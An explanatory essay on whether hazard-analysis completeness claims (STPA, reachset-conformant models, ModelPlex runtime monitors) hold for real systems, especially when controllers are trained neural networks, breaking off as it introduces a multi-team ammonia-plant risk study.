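# Validity of the system model behind hazard completeness claims when controllers are learned

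## What it means for a hazard analysis to be complete relative to a model

Engineers use hazard analysis to work out how a system, such as an aircraft or a chemical plant, could cause an accident before one happens, and they turn the results into safety requirements. Bell Laboratories developed one of the most popular methods, fault tree analysis, in 1961 for the Minuteman missile. The analyst starts from an unwanted event, such as an accidental launch, and traces it back to combinations of failed components. Thomas (2012), in *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis*, objects that in systems full of software an accident can happen with every component working as designed, so a search for failures will miss it.

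In any hazard analysis, the analysts work from a system model, which describes the system using a diagram, a list of parts and states, and some assumptions about the surroundings. If they have gone through all of it, they can fairly claim to have considered every hazard the model can express. Whether they have considered every hazard of the real system depends on how well the model matches that system. This is harder to establish when a controller is a neural network, because its behaviour came from training and nobody wrote it down.

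### The four steps of STPA

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a newer method that treats safety as a control problem. The STPA Handbook (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) divides the method into four steps.

First, stakeholders list the losses they consider unacceptable (deaths, a wrecked aircraft, a failed mission), and analysts derive hazards from those losses. A hazard is a system state that leads to a loss under worst-case environmental conditions. For example, a release of radioactive material from a power station is a hazard, but the wind that carries it towards a city is not, because the designers cannot control the wind.

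Second, the analysts draw a control structure, a diagram of controllers, the processes they control, the commands going down and the feedback coming up. Third, they ask in which contexts each command, or control action, would lead to a hazard. Each such combination of command and context is an unsafe control action. Fourth, they look for loss scenarios, which explain how an unsafe control action could occur or how a correct command could fail to take effect.

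A control action can be unsafe in four ways: the controller withholds it when it is needed, gives it when it does harm, gives it at the wrong time or out of order, or applies it for too short or too long a time. Leveson and Thomas call these four categories "provably complete", but this claim covers the ways of giving or withholding a command, not whether the analysts have thought of all the contexts. In a footnote to his doctoral thesis, which has the same title as the 2012 report, Thomas (2013) mentions that early uses of STPA had no "applied too long" category. It was added in 2011, after a more systematic procedure turned up hazardous actions that nobody had found before.

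### Two different things called a model

In every loop of a control structure, a controller sends control actions through actuators to a controlled process, and sensors return feedback. The controller contains a process model, which holds its assumptions about the controlled process, and a control algorithm, which is the rule for picking an action given the process model and other inputs. Engineers call a human operator's process model a mental model. Leveson (2026) points out in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* that a software controller's process model may be no more than a few stored variables.

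The handbook's running example is an aircraft's brake control unit. The unit brakes automatically after touchdown, so its process model must include whether the aircraft has landed, which it can update from switches that sense weight on the wheels. The unit also pulses the brakes in a skid, so the model must include whether the aircraft is skidding, which requires feedback on wheel speeds.

The controller's process model and the analysts' system model are easy to confuse, partly because both can be wrong in the same accident. When the Mars Polar Lander deployed its legs during descent, the vibration set off the touchdown sensors. The software registered a landing and shut down the descent engines about 40 metres above the surface. The false entry "on the ground" was a fault in the process model. But the description people worked from had a gap long before the software held that false value,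 because the software requirements did not mention the spurious signal, which engineers could have expected.

STPA separates unsafe control actions from their causes with a rule about wording. The context of an unsafe control action has to be the true state of the world. An analyst can write "The brake unit brakes during a normal take-off" but not "The brake unit brakes when it wrongly takes the aircraft to be landing", because the second version includes a cause, which belongs to the fourth step. This rule lets analysts carry out the third step without knowing what is inside the controller.

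### Relative completeness and the train doors

Thomas formalizes the third step. A hazardous control action has four elements: the controller, the command, whether the controller provides or withholds it, and the context. A context assigns one value to each variable the analysts have chosen, so the number of contexts is the product of the numbers of values each variable can take. He then defines one function that is true when providing a command in a given context results in a given hazard, and another that is true when withholding it does.

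A hazard analysis is complete relative to a model when the analysts have judged every control action, both provided and withheld, in every context that the chosen variables can form, against every hazard derived from the chosen losses. If the list of variables is finite, analysts can fully meet this condition, and a computer can check that they have left no combination unjudged.

Thomas's teaching example is a train door controller. There are three hazards: the doors close on a person in the doorway, the doors open when the train is moving or not in a station, and people cannot get out in an emergency. For the command "open doors", the context depends on three two-valued variables: whether the train is moving, whether it is aligned with a platform, and whether there is an emergency. That makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 contexts. Thomas merges some of the rows, but the table below lists all eight. The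 last column gives his verdicts for when the doorway is clear.

| Train | Emergency | Aligned with platform | Hazardous to open? | Hazardous not to open? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Moving | No | No | Yes | No |
| Moving | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Moving | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Stopped | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Stopped | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Stopped | No | No | Yes | No |
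| Stopped | No | Yes | No | No |

The last row covers an ordinary stop at a station. Keeping the doors shut there annoys passengers but leads to none of the three hazards. Thomas notes that it would count as hazardous if the analysts had included inconvenience as a loss. So the table is complete relative to a list of losses as well as a list of variables.

Adding a fourth variable, whether someone is obstructing the doorway, gives 16 contexts and splits the last row in two. Withholding the command is still harmless if the doorway is clear, but it is hazardous if the doors have closed on a person, because the controller does not reopen them. The original verdict of "no" therefore covered both a safe situation and a hazardous one.

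A reader cannot detect this from the eight-row table, because every cell has an answer that is reasonable given its row. The table also passes the test that Thomas proposes for conflicts, cases where acting and not acting are both hazardous, because no row has "yes" in both columns. Thomas acknowledges that the method "still relies on the user's ability to identify the relevant context variables and values". His claim that an automatic listing of combinations is a superset of the hazardous actions, so that the team only has to trim it, therefore holds only for hazardous actions that the chosen variables can describe.

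A careful analyst would probably not miss the doorway, because Thomas's procedure derives variables from the hazards and the first hazard includes a person in the doorway. But the procedure helps only with variables that can be derived from the hazard list. Neither his three hazards nor his tables specify which side of the train the platform is on, so a train that stops in the right place and opens its doors on the wrong side would fall in the last row, marked safe. Adding a variable for the platform side would fix that and bring the table to 32 rows, but the table would still not cover any other condition the analyst had left out.

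Thomas's larger case suggests that the problem can arise without carelessness. He analysed the command to close the main steam isolation valve in a generalised version of a pressurised-water reactor. Closing the valve isolates a steam generator after a rupture or leak, but also cuts off a route by which the reactor loses heat. Three of his variables describe ruptures and leaks. With only those variables, the table gives a simple rule, which is to close the valve if there is a rupture or leak and otherwise leave it open. The fourth variable is whether the plant's other systems can supply enough cooling. Adding it expands the table to 16 rows, and in seven of them closing the valve and leaving it open are both hazardous.

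After consulting nuclear engineers and regulators, Thomas reported that earlier safety analyses may not have examined those seven rows for this valve. He also found that current valve controllers do not account for the other cooling systems and may close the valve on any rupture. His choice of the less bad action in each row was an assumption for experts to review. Still, the missing variable was an ordinary one, and the nuclear industry has a long tradition of safety analysis.

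### Three ways a system model can be wrong

A model can omit a variable, include something false, or include something that is no longer true. It helps to distinguish these errors because they call for different remedies.

A false description is often an assumption that a verdict depends on. In Thomas's 2012 report, for example, the table rows for a moving train in an emergency have a "no" in the last column, meaning that it is not hazardous to keep the doors shut, even if there is a fire on board. This verdict assumes that passengers can walk through to the next car. If the doors between the cars are locked, the "no" is wrong, even though the table includes the relevant variable and row. Someone could discover this error by inspecting the train, but when a model omits something, the table has no entry for it that they could check.

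A change to the system can make part of the table false even after a successful check. Suppose the operator starts running longer trains, and the last car now extends past the platform. "Aligned with platform" used to mean that every door had a platform in front of it. It no longer does, so the entries that rely on that meaning are now wrong, even though the table hasn't changed.

All three occurred together in the 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant at Moerdijk in the Netherlands, which Leveson has analysed. The explosion happened as operators restarted a reactor after maintenance. The plant's designers had not recognised the risks of start-up, an omission, and the automatic control system, set up for normal running, gave the operators little help. Designers and operators also wrongly believed that nitrogen flow was not critical, so the work instructions left it out. Everyone assumed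 that the catalyst would not react with ethylbenzene, the liquid used to warm the reactor. Tests had once shown this, but the catalyst's composition later changed and nobody repeated them. Leveson counts the hazard analysts' own incorrect understanding of the plant among the important causes.

In engineering, verification means checking that a system or an analysis meets its stated specification within a model. Examples are confirming that all eight rows have verdicts and proving that a door program never sends "open" in a row where opening is hazardous. Validation means checking that the model fits the real system well enough for its purpose, for example by finding out whether people get caught in doorways or whether the alignment signal is ever wrong. Software can do much of the verification. For validation, Thomas concedes that models of the non-software parts of a system are usually incomplete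 and only approximate physical reality, so he leaves the final judgement of each row to engineers. A verified result applies to the real system only if the model stands in a suitable relation to it, which formal-methods researchers call conformance.

### The two boxes that training leaves blank

An analyst can fill in most of a control loop from the design. Suppose a manufacturer replaced an aircraft's brake unit with a trained network that had the same inputs and outputs.

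| Box in the loop | Brake unit written by engineers | Trained network in the same place |
|---|---|---|
| Control actions | Brake, by a stated amount | Same |
| Actuators | Hydraulic valves | Same |
| Controlled process | Wheels and brakes on a runway | Same |
| Sensors and feedback | Wheel speeds, weight on wheels, throttle lever angle | Same |
| Process model | Landed; skidding; take-off rejected; crew requests braking | Blank |
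| Control algorithm | Brake on landing or rejected take-off; pulse in a skid | Blank |

"Blank" here means that there is no description of what the network does in terms of the analysts' variables. Such a description would cover whether anything inside the network stands for "landed", what sets it, and what follows from it. The manufacturer still has every number in the network and can compute its output for any input.

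The third step of STPA still applies when the controller is learned. Analysts judge actions against the true state of the world, so the table for a learned brake controller would have the same rows as the table for the old one, and would be just as complete or incomplete. The first thing lost is a cross-check that Thomas describes for existing designs. Analysts check that the controller's process model includes every variable in the hazardous contexts, since a controller with no information about alignment cannot reliably avoid opening the doors away from a platform. His formal method goes further and treats the analysts' variables and the process model's variables as identical. That is a reasonable instruction to engineers who are about to write a controller, but for a trained network it is an empirical claim that may be false.

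The fourth step is weakened more. In one of the handbook's scenarios, the wheel speed can momentarily read zero during anti-skid braking, so the brake unit registers that the aircraft has stopped and withholds the brakes while the aircraft is still rolling. An analyst can write this scenario because the design shows an entry for "stopped" and what updates it. With the trained network, the analyst still knows that the reading can drop to zero, but can only guess how a zero will affect the network until someone tests it.

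*STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2024) presents a newer version of the fourth step that divides the controller into more parts, with separate boxes for its responsibilities, its interpretation of feedback and its current internal state. The central question is why a controller would issue an unsafe command even though its input correctly showed the situation. Thomas's simplest advice is to ask the experts on the system. On one real project, they gave answers such as "it is designed to default to this value if that happens" in under 15 minutes, but for a learned controller there may be nobody who knows why it would issue the command.

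The STPA handbook puts pilots and air traffic controllers into its diagrams without any executable model of them, but analysts have other ways to fill in a human operator's boxes. Pilots have procedures and training records, and investigators can ask them what they thought was happening. At Moerdijk, Leveson could reconstruct that the operators regarded the alarms as normal and thought the reactor was warming up too slowly, which explains why they decided to add heat. A network trained to work the brakes has no procedures to read and cannot be interviewed, so analysts have to fill in its two boxes by experimenting on its internals or watching what it does.

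## When a safety result about a model holds for the real system

### Proofs about programs

On 5 October 1960, the American early-warning radar at Thule, Greenland, signalled that a large number of Soviet missiles were heading for the United States. The moon had risen and was reflecting the radar signals back to earth. In *The Limits of Correctness*, Smith (1985) sees no reason to think that a proof of the software's correctness would have prevented the false alarm. The designers had not predicted the reflection, so their specification would not have covered it.

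Such proofs belong to program verification, a branch of computer science in which researchers write a formal specification of what a program should do, then prove that any machine following the program will satisfy it. Smith's example is a program that splits a number C into two factors, A and B, with the specification that A × B = C. Given 14, the program returns 1 and 14, which satisfies the specification but is useless. If the programmer rules out 1 as a factor, −1 and −14 still satisfy it. The proof is sound each time, but it shows only that two descriptions, the program and the specification, agree. Smith wants computer scientists to call this "relative consistency" instead of correctness. In much the same way, a hazard analysis is complete only relative to its model of the system.

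Smith places a model between the program and the world. Proofs concern the link between program and model, and so do simulations, because programmers define them in terms of a model. He writes that nobody has a theory of the link between model and world. He attributes this to the nature of models rather than to sloppy work, since a model is useful because it leaves most things out, but a machine acts in the full world. People mostly come to trust programs through long experience with them in their real setting, which nobody could get with a missile defence system.

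Fetzer (1988), in *Program Verification: The Very Idea*, argued that a general and completely reliable guarantee of program performance by proof is "not even a theoretical possibility". He reasoned that mathematicians can prove things about an algorithm because it is a logical structure, but a program in a computer is part of a chain of physical causes, and people learn what physical causes do only from experience. He was arguing mainly against Tony Hoare, a founder of the field, who had written that deduction from a program's text could in principle reveal all the consequences of executing it.

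Fetzer's article caused an uproar. In *Editorial Process Verification* (1989), Ardis, Basili and eight others, including Nancy Leveson, who later developed STPA, called it ill-informed, irresponsible and dangerous. They accused Fetzer of attacking a straw man, saying that nobody in the field promised absolute certainty about hardware. Fetzer replied that Hoare and Edsger Dijkstra had promised it. He also distinguished absolute verification, which is conclusive but applies only to abstract objects, from relative verification, which applies to physical systems but is never conclusive. Leveson's later view was close to Smith's. In a column that the blogger egdaylight quotes, she wrote that formal verification "can show only the consistency of two formal models".

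Fetzer's claim that verification is impossible is easy to refute if taken literally. Verifying a program means comparing it with a specification, and Ladkin (2019), in *Fetzer*, points out that the proof takes a single step if everything satisfies the specification. This refutes Fetzer's wording more than it answers his concern, because a specification that rules nothing out doesn't help someone who wants to know whether the brakes will work.

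William Bevier and two colleagues gave a better reply in a letter that Barwise (1989) discusses at length in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*. They conceded that a physical logic gate does not always behave like its mathematical counterpart, but argued that the difference is small and that anyone who thinks it fatal would have to give up physics too. Barwise, a logician, largely agreed. He saw program verification as ordinary applied mathematics and thought problems arise when people mistake the model for the thing it represents, an error he calls the Fallacy of Identification.

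Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, says that Fetzer's argument works only against someone who would give up testing altogether. He asked a colleague what is left to test in seL4, an operating system kernel with a full proof. The answer included code that the proof takes for granted, the kernel's timing, and whether its interface is the one people intended. He also mentions a study that found bugs in the unverified parts of the CompCert compiler. The remaining errors were thus in the parts the model did not cover, which is a real achievement for proof, though Smith would have predicted it.

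Both sides accept that a proof covers a model and that how well the model fits the machine is an empirical question. They disagree about how much this matters, and the answer depends on what the model describes. Barwise thought that models of computers were unusually good but that models of a computer's surroundings and users were not. He wrote that modelling the computer or the solar system is "a piece of cake" by comparison. The same issue affects how to read Hoare's sentence, which Barwise had quoted without the words "in any given environment", as the mathematician Richard Dudley noticed. Barwise replied that "environment" can mean the physical surroundings or a mathematical model of them, and that the consequences of running a program can be deduced only for the model.

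### Why open systems resist verification

Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994), in *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences*, took up the same problem for models of groundwater and buried nuclear waste. They use "verify" to mean establish as true, which is a stronger sense than engineers give it. They argue that this is possible only in a closed system, such as a mathematical proof, where the symbols mean what people have decided they mean. A model of an aquifer is open because hydrologists never know all its inputs, they measure rock properties on samples much smaller than the blocks in the model, and their data depend on further assumptions.

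They illustrate this with the sentence "If it rains tomorrow, I will stay home and revise this paper." It rains, but a visitor finds nobody home because the writer's mother has died. The writer stated the intention honestly but hadn't allowed for everything that could happen.

Successful predictions cannot prove that a model of an open system is true. If a writer stays home whenever it rains, a visitor who finds the writer at home still cannot conclude that it is raining. Inferring a true model from a correct prediction is the same mistake, called affirming the consequent. Different models may produce the same output, and two errors in one model may cancel out. Oreskes and colleagues therefore speak of confirmation, which comes in degrees and grows with the number and variety of successful tests. They are especially wary of calibration, where modellers adjust a model until it reproduces the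 data, because the adjustment forces the fit. They cite a review of five follow-up studies of groundwater models in which none of the models had predicted the future accurately.

Part of this disagreement is about what "validation" means. Rykiel (1996) found that some ecologists called validation essential while others called it impossible. Engineers who validate a model ask whether it fits well enough for a purpose, and Oreskes and colleagues don't object to calling a fit good or poor. The remaining objection is that a model can match every past observation and still fail when conditions change. This objection applies fully to safety claims because they are always about the future.

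### Building the thing to fit the model

The gap between model and reality is much smaller for a logic gate than for an aquifer. Edward Lee, a computer scientist at Berkeley, explains that when a model and a thing disagree, a scientist changes the model and an engineer changes the thing. Nobody can alter an aquifer to suit a simulation, but a chip maker starts from a logical design, makes silicon that behaves like it, and throws away the chips that don't. In *The Past, Present and Future of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Lee (2015) counts synchronous digital logic among the most successful models, partly because it allows exactly one behaviour for a given starting state and inputs, and manufacturers can produce hardware that follows it faithfully. He wants engineers to do the same for systems that join computers to physical processes, with timing as precise in the software as it is in the circuits.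 He still insists on distinguishing the model from the thing it describes.

Safety engineers routinely use this second route, and not only for hardware. Railways fence their tracks to make the assumption "nobody is on the line" closer to true. The brake control unit in the STPA Handbook has an entry for "landed" because a designer decided to include one and programmers then wrote software to match.

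Training is a limited way to make a real system match its model. Developers adjust a network until its behaviour comes close to a target, given as examples or a reward, and they can discard a network that performs badly and train another. But the target covers a finite set of situations and doesn't specify how the network should represent them. A chip maker can compare a circuit with its design gate by gate, whereas a developer who wants to know whether a network has something that stands for "landed" has no such design and must study the network empirically.

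Engineers can still make the system match its model in two places. First, a trained network is a long list of multiplications and additions, which a chip can carry out as faithfully as any other program. A model of the network as arithmetic is therefore excellent, although it doesn't describe landings or skids. Second, engineers can put a simple limiter after the network that blocks any command outside a stated range. The statement "the controller never commands more than this pressure" is then true whatever the network does. This is the idea behind run-time assurance. Training rules out this approach only for the process model and the control algorithm.

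### Why safety transfers when the model contains the system

For the scientist's route, a safety proof needs less than a true model. Suppose a model has some uncertainty built in, so that for a given starting state and a given series of inputs it predicts a set of possible outputs at each moment. This is its reachable set. Lützow and Althoff (2024), in *Reachset-Conformant System Identification*, call a model reachset-conformant if, for every test case and every time step k, its reachable set contains everything the real system could produce:

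Y_k(system) ⊆ Y_k(model)

Now let U_k be the outputs that count as unsafe at step k, and suppose someone has proved that the model never reaches them, so that Y_k(model) ∩ U_k is empty. Then

Y_k(system) ∩ U_k ⊆ Y_k(model) ∩ U_k = ∅

and the system never reaches them either. The condition is necessary as well as sufficient. If the system could produce even one output outside the model's set, that output might be the unsafe one, and the model would pass while the system failed.

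This is at least a partial theory of Smith's right-hand link. It also weakens one of Oreskes's objections. Two models may explain brake fade differently, but if both include everything the brake can do, a safety proof about either one holds for the brake, and nobody has to find out which explanation is true.

Reachset conformance, however, covers only the outputs that the model has. If analysts leave out an influence on those outputs, such as rain, a wide enough set can still contain its effects. Widening does not help when they leave out an outcome, such as which side of the train the platform is on, because the model has no set for that outcome. Reachset conformance therefore cannot add hazards to the list.

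The other limit is that engineers don't have the real system's reachable set, only measurements of the system. Lützow and Althoff say that with a finite number of measurements, one can check conformance for those samples but cannot prove it in general. A single measurement outside the model's reachable set disproves conformance, but even a thousand inside it don't guarantee that the next one will be inside too.

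A small example shows how a sound proof and a false model fit together. A car travels at 20 m/s, which is 72 km/h, and an obstacle stands 35 metres ahead. The model says that the brakes slow the car by somewhere between 6 and 8 m/s². The stopping distance is v²/2a:

| Deceleration | Stopping distance | Obstacle at 35 m |
|---|---|---|
| 8 m/s² | 25 m | Stops short |
| 6 m/s² | 33.3 m | Stops short |
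| 5 m/s² (wet road, outside the model) | 40 m | Hits it at about 25 km/h |

Every car that the model allows stops in 25 to 33.3 metres, so the proof of safety is correct for cars that brake at 6 to 8 m/s². The proof is still correct when the road is wet, but it no longer applies to the real car, which now brakes outside that range.

Once somebody has thought of rain, the model is easy to repair. Widening the range of braking deceleration to 5 to 8 m/s² gives stopping distances from 25 to 40 metres. The proof then correctly fails, and the designers can lower the speed limit to 18.7 m/s. A thousand test stops on a dry track would never have suggested the change. Taylor, Louis and Mocko (2025), in *Axioms for Model Fidelity Evaluation*, illustrate the general point with the approximation sin x ≈ x. It is within 1 percent up to about 14 degrees but off by 57 percent at a right angle, so nobody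 can judge its accuracy without knowing the range. They add that modellers can compare a model only with their best recorded knowledge of the world, never with the world directly. A comparison with records that omit wet roads therefore can't show that the model is wrong about them.

The example also assumes that the brakes act at once, but on a test bench described below, the hydraulic unit took 0.14 seconds to respond. A car at 20 m/s covers 2.8 metres in that time, which lengthens the worst dry stop from 33.3 metres to 36.1.

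### Fitting the uncertainty to a real brake

Lützow, Urbano and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems*, tried to build such models from measurements on a car brake. They start with an ordinary model that makes a single prediction, taken from physics or fitted to separate data. They then add uncertain terms wherever the model might be wrong, for instance in the friction or the sensor readings. Finally, they use a linear program, a standard kind of optimisation, to find limits for these terms that make the reachable sets as small as possible while still containing every measurement. They minimise the sets because a model that allowed any outcome would otherwise pass.

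The brake came from the front wheel of an electric car. In eight test runs, the bench braked it from the equivalent of 100 km/h at the same commanded pressure. The disc was hot or cool, dry, sprayed with water, or left to corrode for several days beforehand. An ordinary model fitted to six of the runs together had a mean-square error in predicting pressure roughly 8 to 17 times that of models fitted to one run each. The set-based model fitted to the same six runs contained all six, as well as the two runs that the team had held back.

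That result is fair, but those two runs were easy. Both were dry, and each combined temperatures and surfaces that already appeared among the other six runs, so they tested whether the model could handle a new mixture of familiar conditions. Holding back the run with water on the disc would have been a more informative test for the wet road in the braking example.

The team also derives a guarantee for future runs. Let n be the number of limits that the linear program fits, and m the number of test runs. The chance that a new run stays inside the predicted sets from start to finish is, on average, at least

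1 − n / (m + 1)

The average is over the different sets of test runs the engineers might have recorded. The formula gives the following for the models in the study.

| Model | Limits fitted | Runs used | Guaranteed coverage | Runs needed for 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole brake, from physics | 6 | 6 | 14% | 599 |
| Friction part | 3 | 8 | 67% | 299 |
| Hydraulic part, as a neural network | 18 | 8 | None | 1,799 |
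| Hydraulic and friction parts joined | 21 | 8 | None | 2,099 |

Where the table has "none", the formula gives a number below zero. Even 14 percent is optimistic, because the team fitted the underlying model on the same six runs. Lützow and colleagues say that eight runs are enough only to demonstrate the method and that a useful guarantee would take many more. A few hundred brake tests are affordable for most products, but with six limits, guaranteeing at most a one-in-a-million chance of leaving the predicted set would take about six million runs.

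The guarantee also requires the new run to be exchangeable with the recorded ones, meaning roughly that it could have been any one of them. More data does not by itself ensure this. Every run on the bench used the same pressure, so the formula does not apply to gentle braking. Each recording lasted 1.5 seconds, whereas a car slowing at 8 m/s² needs about 3.5 seconds to stop from 100 km/h. The objection about the future therefore still applies, because the statistics that turn "we have seen no exceptions" into a number rely on the future resembling the past.

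In one experiment, a change to the real system made its model invalid. The team doubled one setting in the software that controls brake pressure and recorded a ninth run. The pressure rose faster than before, and between 0.2 and 0.4 seconds it left the old model's predicted set. The team then widened the limits. The new set contained the ninth run because the calibration uses that run as a constraint. Oreskes would call this a forced fit, and it is no evidence about a tenth run. The method does allow a quick repair, after which engineers can repeat the safety check with the wider set. The team says that a statistical guarantee for the changed system has to wait for enough new measurements.

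### Joining parts, and whether a learned controller can be one of them

The main theorem in the brake study is that if each part of a system has a reachset-conformant model, then the model made by joining them is reachset-conformant to the whole system. This holds for parts connected in series, in parallel or in a feedback loop, and so for any diagram built from these connections.

In the series case, the hydraulic model predicts a set of pressures that contains the real pressure, and the engineers feed that whole set into the friction model. Since the friction model is conformant for every pressure it may receive, the set of braking torques it predicts must include the real one. For a loop, the same argument runs forward through time. The real input at the first step lies in the model's set, so the real output does too. The real input at the second step therefore also lies in the model's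 set, and so on. This works only if each input depends on outputs from earlier steps and not on the output of the same step.

The theorem also requires each model to be conformant for every input that the rest of the system might send it. Wherever the connection between two parts is uncertain, the model of the connection must contain its real behavior. In the statistical version, the chances of a miss in each part add up, which is why the joined brake in the table has 21 limits. The test runs for a part must also be exchangeable with that part's runs inside the complete system.

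This approach does not depend on what a part is made of, so the team could treat the hydraulic unit as a black box. They trained a small neural network with 16 hidden units to predict the unit's pressure from the previous ten readings and commands, then fitted limits around the network's errors. The resulting sets contained all eight runs but were wider than those of the physics-based model. The network is only the engineers' model of the unit and does not control anything.

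The theorem would allow analysts to treat a learned controller as they treated the hydraulic unit, by fitting limits around the readings it takes in and the commands it puts out. Collecting data is easier for a network, because anyone who has its weights can compute its output for as many inputs as they like, while a hydraulic unit yields data only as fast as someone can run it. For small networks with simple sensors, researchers can calculate bounds that hold for every input in a range, as they did for the controllers of small racing cars, so that part of the problem needs no statistics.

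For a network that researchers cannot bound in this way, the extension looks much weaker. Pressure in a pipe rises and falls gradually, so a slightly wrong model is usually off by a small amount. But a controller may switch from no braking to full braking when some internal quantity crosses a threshold. If the analysts' model puts that threshold slightly off, its set of possible commands near that point must include both "brake fully" and "do not brake" to contain the real command. Such a model is conformant, but analysts cannot use it to prove that the car stops.

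The exchangeability condition can also fail for parts of the system that are not learned. The controller's commands determine how the brake is used, and the brake's response determines the controller's next input. Data collected under the old controller therefore describe the brake only as that controller used it. A learned controller might pulse the pressure in a pattern that does not appear in those data, and the statistical guarantee for the hydraulic unit would then no longer apply, even though the unit itself had not changed. In the brake study, changing one parameter of a conventional controller pushed the pressure outside the predicted set, and retraining a network can change all of its parameters at once.

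Even a complete success would help with only part of a hazard analysis. With a set that contains every command the network can give, analysts can check whether an unsafe control action is possible, but they can't tell why the network would give one.

### Checking the model while the system runs

Even if nobody can prove beforehand that a model covers everything the real system can do, a computer can check while the system runs whether its behavior still fits the model. Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer introduced ModelPlex, a method for doing this, in 2014. It starts from a model that has already been proved safe and describes both the controller's choices and the physics, usually as differential equations. From this model, ModelPlex derives a formula that compares two successive sets of sensor readings and is true only if the model allows the change from the first to the second. ModelPlex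 also produces a proof that the formula is correct, so programmers don't have to trust that they translated the model into a test correctly. As long as every check succeeds and the readings are accurate, the system has behaved like some run of the model, and the safety proof covers what it has done so far.

In the braking example, a monitor could check every tenth of a second whether hard braking has cut the car's speed by 0.6 to 0.8 m/s, as the model predicts. On the wet road the speed falls by only 0.5 m/s, so the first check fails. By then the car is travelling at 19.5 m/s, 33 metres from the obstacle, and needs 38 metres to stop. It hits the obstacle even though the monitor detected the model's error almost at once. If the car had tested its brakes 45 metres from the obstacle, the warning would have come in time for it to stop.

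Mitsch and Platzer deal with this by adding a look-ahead check. Before a command takes effect, the monitor computes whether the system would still be safe at the next check even if the physics departed from the model by a stated amount. If not, it switches to a fallback action such as braking early. For the car, a margin that allowed for 5 m/s² would have been enough. But someone has to choose the margin, which is one more assumption about the world. The fallback's safety proof also rests on a model, and if that is the model that has just turned out to be wrong, the proof no longer covers the fallback. Engineers can reduce this risk by proving the fallback safe under much weaker assumptions than they use for normal driving, but this reduces performance.

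ModelPlex is more useful against controller errors, because it can act on them before they cause harm. A separate check compares each command with those the verified model allows in the current state, and blocks any others. The controller can be anything, including a trained network whose process model nobody understands. The check would prevent such a network from delaying braking until 30 metres from the obstacle.

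All of these checks use the model's variables and sensor readings. A monitor built from Thomas's eight-row table would not flag a train that opened its doors on the side away from the platform.

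## How safety engineers validate their models, and how well the models predict

The engineers who modelled the car brake could compare their predictions with pressures recorded on a test bench. Analysts who draw an STPA control structure have no such measurements, because no instrument can detect a missing arrow in a diagram. They can instead ask people who know the system, compare the diagram with past incidents, or have another team repeat the work.

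### How often anyone checks

In *The State of the Practice in Validation of Model-Based Safety Analysis*, Sadeghi and Goerlandt (2021) examined 151 articles published in the journal *Safety Science* between 2010 and 2019. They recorded whether each article included an attempt to validate its model, then tested whether this varied with the industry, the country, the type of model, the stage of the system's life, or the article's focus on safety, risk, reliability or resilience. None of these made a detectable difference (the p-values were between 0.49 and 0.61, and the usual threshold for significance is below 0.05). With 151 articles spread over so many categories, the study could have missed a modest difference, but it would probably have detected the effect of a firm rule requiring validation in one industry.

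In a later doctoral thesis, *Validation in Risk and Hazard Analysis in Safety-Critical Industries*, Sadeghi concluded that validation is not common practice among researchers. Practitioners in safety-critical industries find it hard because they lack clear guidance. Sadeghi therefore proposed 15 tests for STPA, drawing on validation theory from related fields. The tests go through the analysis step by step and assess whether it is comprehensive, accurate and credible.

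For the control structure of Thomas's train doors, those three words require different checks. To check whether the diagram is comprehensive, a reviewer would ask who else can open a door, such as a guard with a key or a passenger who pulls an emergency handle. To check whether it is accurate, the reviewer would trace the arrow labelled "aligned with platform" to a real sensor and see whether its signal arrives before the doors can open. To check whether it is credible, the reviewer would ask drivers and door engineers whether they recognise their train in it. The reviewer might settle the sensor question in an afternoon with a wiring diagram, but can't confirm that the diagram includes everyone who can open a door, because nobody has a complete list of controllers to compare it with.

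Sadeghi interviewed STPA experts about the tests. They liked having clear guidance for each step and found some of the less familiar tests worth considering. This is evidence that the tests look right to people who know the field (face validity), but not that analyses which pass them miss fewer hazards than analyses which fail. Sadeghi says the framework needs further testing.

Safety engineers often validate a model with both expert opinion and incident records. *Using occurrence data to map the elements* (MacKinnon, 2022) describes how a project validated a model of collision risk for ships in congested waterways. The team sorted incident records into the model's categories, and experts from outside the project judged the model's barriers against collision. Sorting can expose a gap in the model if an incident fits no category. The test is weak if the categories are broad, because almost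 any incident can be classed as "human error".

Companies can also point to SAE's *System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) Standard for All Industries* (2025), which defines the steps of the method and the documents a team should produce. SAE, an engineering standards body, says companies can use it to demonstrate that they have carried out an effective STPA. An auditor using the standard could confirm that a team drew a control structure and judged every control action in it, without learning about the guard's key. Such an audit would verify the analysis but leave open whether the model is valid.

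Rae, Alexander and McDermid (2014) point out in *Fixing the Cracks in the Crystal Ball* that people need the results of a risk assessment before anything has happened, and often about events that will never happen. Nobody can check such results directly, so engineers argue instead that they followed a sound process. Rae and colleagues used the literature and published peer reviews to list ways in which that process goes wrong, including analysing an incorrect or misunderstood description of the system, ignoring operations such as start-up and maintenance, and assuming that the system's required behaviour is safe. The paper classes all of these as flaws that make an assessment invalid, because the error they introduce is much larger than the uncertainty the analysts set out to measure. The explosion at Moerdijk involved at least the first two of these flaws.

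### Seven analyses of one ammonia plant

When several teams analyse the same system independently, the differences between their results give some idea of how much the results depend on the analysts. In 1992, Aniello Amendola and colleagues published a European exercise of this kind on chemical risk. In a later project, ASSURANCE, which ran from 1998 to 2001, seven teams analysed the same ammonia store. *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) reports the results.

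The store, which supplied a fertiliser plant, had a refrigerated tank for 15,000 tonnes of ammonia, ten pressurised tanks, a ship terminal, a pipeline and a station for road tankers. The teams came from research institutes, a university, a consultancy and the British safety regulator. They received the same documents, visited the site once, and saw the answers to one another's questions. Each team then identified hazards and carried out a quantitative risk analysis, in which analysts estimate how often each accident will happen and how much harm it will do.

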